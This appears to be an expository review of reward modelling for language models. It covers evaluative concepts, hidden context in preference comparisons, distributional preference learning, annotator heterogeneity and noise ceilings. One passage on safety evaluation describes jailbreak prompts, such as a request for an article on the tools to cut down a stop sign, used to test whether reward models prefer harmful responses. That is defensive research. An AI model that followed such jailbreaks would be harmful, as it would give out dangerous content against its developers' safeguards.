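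Reward models don't necessarily avoid this problem by learning from comparisons, because comparisons can depend on context too. Väyrynen points out that they are independent of context only for words that measure a single quality. A three-hundred-year-old redwood is older than any bumblebee, whatever counts as old in the conversation. But whether one injury is "more painful" than another can depend on how much weight the speaker gives to intensity and how much to duration. "A better answer" surely involves at least as many qualities as "more painful". A developer who can't find a pattern in her comparisons should therefore check whether they come from several contexts, each with its own pattern, before she concludes there is none.

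### Would success on new cases refute shapelessness?

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of annotators whose comparisons they had not trained on. Those choices must follow some pattern that a network can learn, though this may not be enough to show that shapelessness is false.

The conclusion doesn't follow. An accuracy of 69.6% is far from perfect, and the shapelessness thesis allows for rough patterns. Even 99% accuracy would show a pattern only in the kinds of response tested, whereas the thesis is about every possible case.

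It is also unclear what counts as a non-evaluative pattern. A trained network is a long series of multiplications and additions that we could describe completely without evaluative words. If it sorted tactful replies from tactless ones without error, that arithmetic would be a non-evaluative test for tact. But Väyrynen defines the thesis as denying that the cases share a "real similarity" that is intelligible without the evaluative word. A defender could say that billions of multiplications separate the tactful replies from the rest without revealing any similarity among them. That seems a fair philosophical reply, but it makes no difference to a developer who wants correct scores.

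The most important difficulty is that developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people call things cruel, tactful and funny and often explain why. The reward model therefore isn't an outsider to these judgements. Training on preference data may only have to select among evaluative categories that the language model learned from that writing.

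A direct test would train two reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from a language model trained on ordinary human writing and the other from a language model trained on writing that contains no evaluation. If both did equally well on new cases, reward models would not need the categories that language models absorb from human evaluations. But writing without evaluation would be hard to produce, because people's values affect even which facts they mention. The available experiments are less direct.

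### Moral cases sorted by machine

Marcello Guarini came fairly close to testing an outsider in 2006. He trained small neural networks on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The descriptions included details such as the motive or the consequences. The networks had no earlier training on human writing and no moral principles to follow, but they could classify cases outside their training data. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can judge cases without principles. Guarini thought some classification was possible this way, but that principles better explain how people *reclassify* a case.

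Guarini decided what to put in the descriptions given to these networks, and as an insider he already knew that motives matter. The networks therefore never had to separate motives from details such as the colour of the killer's shirt or the day of the week, whereas McDowell's outsider would have to do so without help.

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used richer cases and many more judges. It included 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. In an online survey, 101 people chose whether to blame the act, support it or stay neutral.

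Their system, COMETH, first groups scenarios about the same act by how people's verdicts divided. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of the judges supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH put this scenario in a group that averaged 59%, 33% and 8%. A language model then lists short non-evaluative features that the scenarios in a group share and the others lack. Finally, COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature, uses the features to assign a scenario to a group, and predicts the group's most common verdict.

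These predictions matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked to judge the scenario directly. Morlat and colleagues correctly present this as a doubling, but random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. Always giving the most common verdict for each type of act might also do much better than 30%. The result is some evidence that non-evaluative features can predict moral verdicts, but the comparison with language models makes it look more impressive than it is.

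COMETH's features may not be entirely independent of human evaluation either. Those for the farmer include "Late at night", "Rural barn" and "Armed attacker", although the scenario mentions only a stranger walking towards a barn. Many human readers would also assume a threat, and that assumption probably helps to predict their verdicts. But someone with only the stated facts and no sense of what people find threatening would have no reason to add an armed attacker.

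### What language models contain before preference training

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for evaluative categories inside 14 open language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and half had been further trained to follow instructions. The team gave each model phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with words like "good" than with words like "wrong". They then changed a word or two, such as "Comforting" to "Mocking", and measured how much this changed the result.

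A part of the network that affects this difference might be responding to moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or only to the word "morally". To tell these apart, the team used 227 pairs of phrases, which five annotators had checked without knowing the intended categories. The phrases differed morally in 80 pairs and by another standard in 107, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party) or evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). The other 40 pairs did not involve anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally".

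The team concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. For each head, they copied its output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase and recorded how much the verdict changed. They had already used an earlier set of phrases to choose ten heads in each model that seemed to specialise in morality. These heads did not account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other standards, as would be expected if they did specialise in morality. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

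The ten heads did affect the verdicts. When the phrase included "morally", removing their output reduced the preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs and by 28% on pairs about other standards. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference in verdicts between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. The same heads even helped to distinguish good luck from bad, such as winning or losing a raffle.

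Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down a model's internal state into many "features", each active on some inputs and inactive on others. The features that had seemed moral turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally", which shows that wording can mislead a search for morality inside a network. Phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Removing the word from a moral phrase reduced the features' activity to between 1 and 33% of its original level.

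The models distinguish moral matters from others. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", the models picked the annotators' category out of five for 81 to 92% of phrases. But this information has only a small effect on the verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing or swapping it weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%. By contrast, a single adjustment, derived from pairs about other standards and applied to the network's internal state, made all 14 models judge moral, non-moral and purely descriptive phrases more favourably.

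Liga and colleagues found the same organisation in models with and without instruction training, so a network can have general machinery for ranking things as better or worse before it trains on any preference comparisons. This makes it quite plausible that reward models depend on categories from human writing, but doesn't prove it, since the team tested no reward models. The phrases were also short and fairly easy to judge. When the models chose between two options labelled A and B, which is closer to what annotators do, the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only six or seven of the 14 models.

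The shared machinery doesn't settle the dispute about shapelessness. McDowell would expect anyone who has mastered evaluative concepts to treat comforting a child and verifying a statistic as alike in being good, even if they are alike in no other way. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could point out that the network computes this likeness from text alone.

### Does learning one value help with another?

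Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, doubts that a reward model trained on one kind of value would be good at judging others, though shared machinery might suggest it would be. He criticises developers for concentrating on moral values and leaving others, such as humour and musical taste, for later. Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the usual targets of human feedback, are arguably all moral virtues. He compares systems trained this way to face classifiers that performed badly on black faces, partly because their training data wasn't diverse enough.

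His main reason is that different values depend on different natural features. Heat and pressure are related, but a device that measures one doesn't automatically measure the other, and he expects the same of moral and aesthetic value. Some values may even require first-hand experience, as it is hard to imagine fully appreciating how delicious chocolate is without tasting it.

The results from Liga and colleagues only partly count against this. They show that language models use the same components to judge morals, manners and hedge-trimming, so Sharadin may exaggerate how separate the required capabilities are. But someone who can call anything good or bad still has to learn what makes a hedge well trimmed, and knowing why it is wrong to mock a child doesn't help. So a developer who wants her reward model to judge jokes should probably collect comparisons of jokes.

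If a reward model relies on categories from human writing, a modest number of labels can teach it a lot, but it will generalize from them in the way its earlier training makes most natural. Suppose some annotators prefer a story in which a grown man dances in costume for his aged parents, because they admire his filial piety. A model trained on plenty of comedy and very little about filial piety might link their choice to silliness and give a high score to a story about a clown.

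## What does a reward model learn when the deciding context is missing?

Even if good responses follow a learnable pattern, that pattern may depend on a fact the reward model never receives. Suppose travellers label the answer "Take the 8.15 train" right or wrong, but the model's input omits the day. The best score the model can give is the answer's average value, which is the share of travellers who label it right (0.71 in this example). But annotators usually compare two responses rather than rate one, and a reward model trained on comparisons can rank two responses in the opposite order to their average values, even with unlimited data.

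Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context can include the day of the week, the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed or a momentary lapse in her judgement.

### A grant that one student in five needs

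In the paper's main example, a company trains an assistant that helps American high-school students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This helps the well-off users slightly, but poorer ones may never learn how they could afford college.

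Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility of a response as u(a, z), where *a* is what the reward model receives and *z* is the hidden context. Here *z* is whether the user's family has a low income. Suppose that 20% of users do and gain 10 units from a reply that mentions the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 unit. A reply that leaves the grant out is worth 0 to everyone. The expected utility of mentioning it is then

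0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2

so mentioning it is better on average. But if users choose whichever reply is better for them, only 20% choose the one with the grant. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces this percentage when the difference between the two scores is

ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

The reward model therefore gives the lower score to the reply with the higher expected utility. The difference in scores would still be −1.39 if the poorer students gained 10,000 units, because a comparison records which reply someone chose but not how much it mattered to them. If users had reported the value of each reply in units, a model trained to minimise squared error would have learned the right average, 1.2.

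### The fitted score follows the Borda count

With only two responses, the one most people choose gets the higher score. With more responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, a response's average chance of being chosen over each alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to any response.

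At the lowest possible loss, a small change to response A's score can't improve the fit. This requires that, added up over all of A's rivals,

total predicted chance of winning = total actual share of wins

The proof also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the ordering. Suppose A has a higher Borda count than B but its score is no higher than B's. The model then predicts that A wins no more often than B against any other response, and at most half the time against B itself, so A's predicted total can't exceed B's. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, and A's actual total is higher, which is a contradiction.

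This can produce odd rankings, as in another of their examples:

| Response | Value to users | Expected utility | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The users who get only 1 from B get nothing from A. So 60% of users prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. In every pair, the majority chooses the response with the higher expected utility. But the best-fitting scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C so often. The model therefore predicts that 54% of users prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. If the developer collects comparisons of only A and B, A gets the higher score. So how a reward model ranks two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included.

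It can also reward dishonest annotators, a problem voting theorists have long known about in the Borda rule. The 60% of users who like A best rank B second and C last. If more than a sixth of them falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average chance of winning a comparison falls below 0.60 and A takes first place. Paid annotators who see a random selection of pairs would find this hard to organise, but it seems more plausible when the comparisons come from customers who care about the outcome.

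Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count as the percentile rank of a response's utility among all the responses, averaged over the hidden contexts. In the grant example, suppose the assistant could write ten replies, and poorer students like the one about the grant best. If well-off students like it least, its Borda count is 0.2. If they rank it above six of the other nine, its count is 0.73. The difference in utility between those two positions may be tiny for a well-off student, but it affects the score much more than how much the grant is worth to a poorer student.

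A developer who dislikes this voting rule can switch to some other rules without collecting new data. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, and would put A first in the table. But it would still leave out the grant, because it also ignores how much people gain or lose.

### When comparisons recover the right order

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks responses by expected utility if two conditions hold. A response's utility in a particular context can differ from its expected utility, and the first condition is that these differences are independent across responses and all have the same distribution. The second is that any advantage in expected utility, however small, gives a response a better than even chance of being preferred.

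If A has a higher expected utility than B and both utilities vary in the same way, A beats B more than half the time. Against any third response, A has the same random variation as B but a higher average, so it wins at least as often as B does. A therefore has the higher Borda count.

Momentary misjudgements might satisfy this condition, if an annotator is equally likely to overrate or underrate any response. The grant example doesn't satisfy it, because a reply that mentions the grant has a residual of 8.8 for poorer students and −2.2 for the others, whereas a reply that leaves it out has a residual of 0 for everyone.

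The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. If harsh annotators value every response 5 units lower than lenient ones do, the residuals aren't independent, but the harshness cancels out when an annotator compares two responses. Hidden context is dangerous when it matters much more for some responses than for others.

### The same choices with different stakes

A better way of fitting scores can't solve the problem in general. Suppose the poorer students gain only 2 units from reading about the grant, instead of 10. The expected utility of mentioning it is then 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the assistant should leave it out. But 20% of users still choose the reply that mentions it. The two populations produce the same comparisons but require opposite rankings, so any method that uses only the comparisons gets at least one of them wrong.

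Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, using two cases. In the first, a response is worth 3 in one context and −1 in another. In the second, it is worth 1 and −3. If the contexts are equally common and the alternative is worth 0, people split evenly in both cases, although the response's expected utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that anonymous preferences aren't enough to determine the average reward. It also shows that direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, follows the Borda count too.

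Whether this is a failure depends on whether expected utility is the right target. That target requires putting one person's gain of 10 and another's loss of 1 on the same scale, which choices alone can't establish. If we multiplied all of one student's utilities by 1,000, she would make the same choices. Someone who doubts that we can compare people's gains and losses could consider the Borda count a reasonable way to vote. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues agree that catering to those people could be dangerous.

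This defence works better for differences between people than for differences between situations. If the hidden context is the day a traveller wants to catch a train, the same person can experience all the gains and losses. She would presumably accept a slightly wordier answer on most days to avoid being stranded on one, but a vote among her judgements on past days would not reflect that preference.

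Some researchers have looked for conditions under which a better fitting method helps. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. It proposes a method that focuses on which answer people prefer rather than exactly how strongly they prefer it, and proves that this method recovers the direction of the population's average preference "under natural conditions". Those conditions must rule out at least one of the two student populations above, because no method can be right about both.

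### Fitting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

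Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If A's average is 1 unit higher and the square root is also 1, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A. If the square root is 4, it predicts 60%. Training maximises the probability of the annotators' actual choices, so responses that divide people should get a wide spread. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so more labels don't necessarily reduce it.

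The first test of distributional preference learning used artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Responses below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Those from 0.8 upwards were worth double their number half the time and nothing otherwise, so their expected utility also equalled their number. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks response 0.9 level with response 0.4. The new method gave a wide spread of scores to each response above 0.8, where the hidden context mattered.

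To summarise a whole dataset, the team used a version of r², the statistic that measures how much variation a regression explains:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses)

If the average scores have a variance of 4 across responses and the typical variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.8. The method then attributes 80% of the variation to the visible text and 20% to hidden context.

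They applied this to HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison doesn't see which instruction the annotator was following, so the instruction is hidden context. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version had an r² of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

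Explained variation falls when the two kinds of label are mixed, which is good evidence that the method can detect a large conflict between instructions. But the team had to create much of that conflict. In the original dataset, harmful requests mostly came with one instruction and ordinary requests with the other, so a model could infer the instruction from the prompt. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, so some of the unexplained variation may come from its errors.

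The individual values of r² mean less than the differences between them. The two versions give different estimates of how much hidden context the helpfulness labels contain, with 11% of the variation in one and 37% in the other. The comparisons also don't fully determine r², which partly depends on how the network happens to score different prompts. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predictions, but it does change the variance of the average scores and therefore r².

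### Playing safe

A developer can use the spread to avoid responses that might be very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a language model. One jailbreak asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The cautious versions below score each response by the 1st percentile of its spread rather than by its average.

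| Training labels and method | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixed, ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mixed, mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mixed, mean-and-variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Mixed, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Mixed, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

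The best cautious model preferred 25 harmful responses, compared with 47 for the ordinary model trained on the same labels. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred seven, but it did no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

Caution would not help the poorer students. Mentioning the grant leaves most users 1 unit worse off, so the low end of its spread is −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out. The mean-and-variance version also gets the averages wrong. It assumes a symmetric normal distribution, so to predict that only 20% of users choose the grant reply, it must give that reply the lower average. The true average is higher, because the few users who want the information gain far more than the others lose.

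These experiments date from 2023 and used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Since then, researchers have mostly studied what a reward model can learn about hidden context from different kinds of question.

### Anchor questions

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise comparisons don't determine the mean and variance that distributional preference learning tries to fit. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as it does with Bradley–Terry scores. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation also leaves them unchanged. A developer who sees a standard deviation of 3 therefore can't tell whether people disagree a lot or the network outputs large numbers throughout.

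This doesn't affect r² itself, since shifting all the averages or doubling everything leaves the ratio unchanged. But it makes a response's spread hard to interpret, or to compare with its spread in another model.

Their solution is to ask about single responses as well as pairs. An anchor question asks whether a response reaches a fixed standard. Suppose that "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "excellent" means at least 1. If we know what share of people think a response reaches each standard, we have two equations for its two unknowns. Let k₁ and k₂ be those shares converted into standard deviations, the reverse of what Φ does. Then

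σ = (1 − 0) / (k₁ − k₂) and μ = 0 + σk₁

If 69% of people call a response acceptable and 31% call it excellent, then k₁ is 0.5 and k₂ is −0.5, so σ is 1 and μ is 0.5. If the shares for a second response are 60% and 40%, μ is still 0.5 but σ is about 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree about twice as much about the second.

The proof assumes that people's valuations follow a normal distribution, and the formula can fail when they don't. In the grant example, suppose the standards are "worth at least 0" and "worth at least 5". The reply that mentions the grant meets both standards for the same 20% of students, so k₁ equals k₂ and the formula divides by zero. The answers would still show that everyone who wants the information values it highly. With more standards, a developer could trace the whole distribution and estimate expected utility directly, if people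 mean much the same thing by each standard.

Fang and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators or AI judges had often disagreed. This improves on a 2025 study by Frick, which they cite as finding that reward models with a mean and variance performed about as well as Bradley–Terry models. Existing datasets rarely include anchor answers, so the team generated them with other reward models and AI judges. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so answers derived from it can't vary as people's would. The experiments show that the extra labels improve predictions, but provide weaker evidence that the fitted spread measures human disagreement.

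### Types of annotator

Another approach is to try to identify the types of annotators in the population. Raheja and Pochhi report without proof that pairwise choices can't identify these types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The underlying argument is in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024).

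They give a short proof that pairs are not enough. Suppose that half of all annotators like a warm tone and the other half dislike it equally strongly. If an annotator who likes warmth chooses response A over B with probability 0.88, one who dislikes it does so with probability 0.12, and the two groups together choose A half the time. The same happens with every pair, so if each annotator makes only one choice, the data look exactly as they would if nobody cared about warmth.

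A choice among three responses can separate these populations. Let the utility of a reply be 2 for warm, 0 for neutral and −2 for cold for someone who likes warmth, and the reverse for someone who doesn't. If people choose according to the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula, their first choices are:

| Population | Warm | Neutral | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like warmth, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
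| Nobody cares about warmth | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Hardly anyone in the divided population chooses the neutral reply, since each side prefers one of the others. To cover this kind of case in general, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in economics in 2012. If enough people choose among at least three options each time, their choices determine the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, that the responses people see are unrelated to their tastes, and that the distribution of tastes doesn't have too many extreme values.

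Rankings of three are not strictly necessary, despite what Raheja and Pochhi report. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that pairs are enough if the developer knows which choices came from the same person and that person has compared enough different pairs. Each person must compare at least as many pairs as there are features. Liu and colleagues' survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so each annotator would have to judge at least 4,096 pairs. They would have to judge each pair several times, because the proof uses the probability of each choice rather than a single answer.

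In an experiment with simulated people, Chidambaram and colleagues gave two personality types exactly opposite tastes and added a third type. Each simulated person made one choice, and an algorithm tried to sort them into types and train a language model for each type. For the opposed types, the resulting models predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when people chose among three options, compared with 52% for one type and 55% for the other when they chose between two. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three options (63%) than with two (65%). Models trained with the correct types reached 71 to 77%, so the algorithm achieved only part of the gain possible when each person's type is known.

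The theorem implies that comparisons can reveal the average taste, since the average follows from the full distribution of tastes. This is consistent with the proof that comparisons can't reveal expected utility, because Chidambaram and colleagues assume a particular kind of randomness in people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a student who gains 10 units from reading about the grant chooses it almost every time, while one who loses 1 unit still chooses it 27% of the time. People with stronger preferences therefore choose more consistently. But consistency is a reliable measure of preference strength only if everyone's choices are equally noisy, because a careful annotator with mild preferences can choose as consistently as a careless one with strong preferences.

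### Asking twice, and allowing no answer

When annotators split evenly on a pair, the developer may want to know whether they belong to two camps or are just guessing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't show which is true. An even split could mean that everyone's answer varies at random, that half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to pick one.

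If the disagreement is random, the developer can average it out. If there are two groups with different preferences, she might train a separate assistant for each. If nobody has a preference, she should stop treating the labels as preferences.

Asking the same annotator twice reveals lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which different annotators disagree − rate at which annotators disagree with themselves)

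Suppose two different annotators disagree half the time. If annotators also change their own answers half the time, lasting disagreement is 0, and they are probably guessing or choosing at random. If they change their own answers only 10% of the time, it is 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. The formula assumes that only an annotator's stable views connect her first and second answers. If she remembered her first answer and repeated it, a guess would look like a stable view, so the developer would have to wait long enough between the two rounds for annotators to forget their answers.

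If an annotator gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, a developer can't tell whether the annotator has a preference but answers somewhat randomly, or has no preference. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals how many have no preference, but not whether the others consistently disagree with each other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer must both repeat questions and let annotators decline in order to measure randomness, lack of preference and consistent disagreement.

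The tests used only simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each pair of responses and up to 64 repeated questions and 64 with the option to decline. Real preference datasets often have one to three labels per pair. To use the method, a developer would probably have to pool many pairs and estimate lasting disagreement for a whole topic, or collect the extra answers for a few important pairs.

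### Which remedies need the context

Most of these methods don't require anyone to record the missing fact:

| Remedy | What the developer must record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons | Where hidden context seems to matter |
| Sign Estimator | Ordinary comparisons | The direction of the average preference, under certain conditions |
| Choices among three | The choices | The distribution of tastes, under certain assumptions |
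| Anchor questions | Verdicts on single responses | The mean and spread on a fixed scale |
| Option to decline | When annotators have no preference | How often forced choices hide this |
| Repeated questions | Which answers came from the same person | How much disagreement lasts |
| Feedback by type of user | Each annotator's type | The average reward across types |
| Adding the context to the input | The context itself | How the verdict changes with it |

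According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, using even minimal information about annotators can improve on the usual method, and full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best single policy. Recording each annotator's type doesn't by itself show how much a response matters to that type, so the developer still has to ask people how much they care or assume that they choose more consistently when they care more.

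Some context is easy to record. A developer who gives annotators two sets of instructions already knows which set applied to each label. If she includes that information in the reward model's input, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the mixed data is no longer hidden. Family income is harder to record because many people would rather not disclose it, and the developer needs it from annotators during training and from the user when the model scores a reply.

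In the grant example, this extra information raises the average gain to 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 units if the assistant mentions the grant only to poorer students, compared with 1.2 if it tells everyone. The assistant could do almost as well without using anyone's income by adding one short sentence that begins "If your family has a low income". If this leaves well-off students only 0.1 units worse off, the average gain is 1.92. But 80% of users would still choose the reply that leaves the grant out, and the fitted difference in scores would still be −1.39.

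## How well do reward models predict fresh human judgements?

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators whose judgements were not in the training data. How good that result is depends on how often the annotators agreed with one another. If people split 60 to 40 over two responses, the best prediction from the text alone is always the more popular response, which will be wrong for 40% of their choices.

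### The highest accuracy anyone could reach

Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. Calculating it requires an assumption about where labels come from, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out the usual one. Some share *p* of a population prefers response A to response B, and one annotator's label is a random draw from that population. The best predictor names whichever response most people prefer, so the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* is its chance of being right. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, averages the corresponding error over all items, which gives

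noise ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half the pairs in a test and 60 to 40 on the other half. The average of 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.75, so no predictor can expect to get more than 75% of single judgements right.

The ceiling is higher if the test counts a majority vote as the right answer. With five annotators per pair, the majority will side with the more popular response on 99% of the first kind of pair and 68% of the second, which makes the ceiling 84%. If the developer asks three annotators and discards every pair on which they disagree, the ceiling rises to 94%. The people and the responses are the same in all three tests, so a reward model can look much better on one benchmark than on another just because the first leaves out disputed pairs.

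The rate at which two people agree is a different number again. In the example, two randomly chosen people give the same verdict on 82% of the first kind of pair (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the second (0.6² + 0.4²), or 67% on average. A predictor can beat that rate by eight points without any special insight, because it always names the popular response, whereas a second annotator sometimes holds the minority view. For choices between two options, an agreement rate *A* only tells us that the noise ceiling lies between

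A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

It is at the lower end if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

### How far people agree about AI outputs

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at about 65% when the prompt doesn't specify the user's identity or goals. This implies a noise ceiling between 65% and 77%. The practitioners' rule of thumb that 68 to 75% is a good validation accuracy falls inside this range, so a reward model that scores 75% on such data may have almost nothing left to learn from the text.

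Agreement can be lower still on matters of taste. *TASTE* (2026) had five designers compare pairs of AI-generated graphic designs. It scores each pair by the share of votes that went to the winner, so a four-to-one split counts as 0.8, and the average is 0.741. *TASTE* presents this as a typical designer's accuracy at predicting the panel, but it overstates how much the designers agree. Random votes would average 0.688, because the winner always gets at least three of the five. An average of 0.741 means that two designers chose the same design between 54% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ceiling on accuracy at predicting a single new designer's choices is therefore between 54% and about 74%.

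Small panels cause the same problem elsewhere. If people split 60 to 40 on an item and three of them label it, the majority's share of the votes will average 76%, so a developer who treats that share as the true level of agreement will set the ceiling too high. Inoshita examined how much this matters using GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with an average of 3.4 emotion labels each. With seven emotion categories, the estimated error rate of a perfect predictor ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. Across all the estimates, the unavoidable share of a real classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share above 100% is impossible. Inoshita's checks consistently supported only the claim that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. These labels describe emotions in human-written texts, but preference datasets often have even fewer labels per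 item, so their noise ceilings deserve as much suspicion.

Human verdicts can be quite predictable even when reward models contradict each other. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects pairs of AI outputs on which reward models disagree as much as possible. On 200 of these pairs, three AI judges matched the human verdict 92.5 to 94.5% of the time. When two reward models favour opposite responses, one of them must be wrong, and on pairs like these, noise in the human judgements can explain few of the errors.

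The ceilings so far apply to a predictor without information about who is judging. If people disagree consistently over time, which a developer can check by asking the same people twice, a model given each person's tastes could do better. Suppose that annotators repeat their earlier choice 90% of the time, without remembering it. By the formula above, the maximum accuracy of a model with complete information about each annotator's stable tendencies would be between 90% and 95%.

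### Accuracy on new judgements

A benchmark helps answer this question only if its labels record human judgements. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, covers chat, safety and reasoning, but its reasoning labels mostly record which answer is correct. A reward model can score well on those by being good at mathematics or programming, regardless of which answer annotators would have preferred.

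Pitis and colleagues used two sets of human choices. One contains 1,000 choices, excluding ties, by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The other, HHH, has 222 pairs that test helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities. For creative writing, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,480 pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. Crowd workers also compared stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for the study. *TripScore* (2025) compares a model's verdicts on travel plans with those of annotators who chose from three possible verdicts.

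| Judgement | Label | Best accuracy reported | Noise ceiling for single judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers (Pitis and colleagues) | One user's choice | 78% | 65–77% if agreement is 65%, probably higher without ties |
| Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness (Pitis and colleagues) | Human preference | 89% | Unknown |
| Stories by people (Fein and colleagues) | Reddit upvotes | 78% | Can't be computed from upvotes |
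| Stories by GPT models (Fein and colleagues) | One crowd worker's choice | 56% | Depends on the split for each pair |
| Travel plans (*TripScore*) | One annotator's verdict | 60% | 72–84% |

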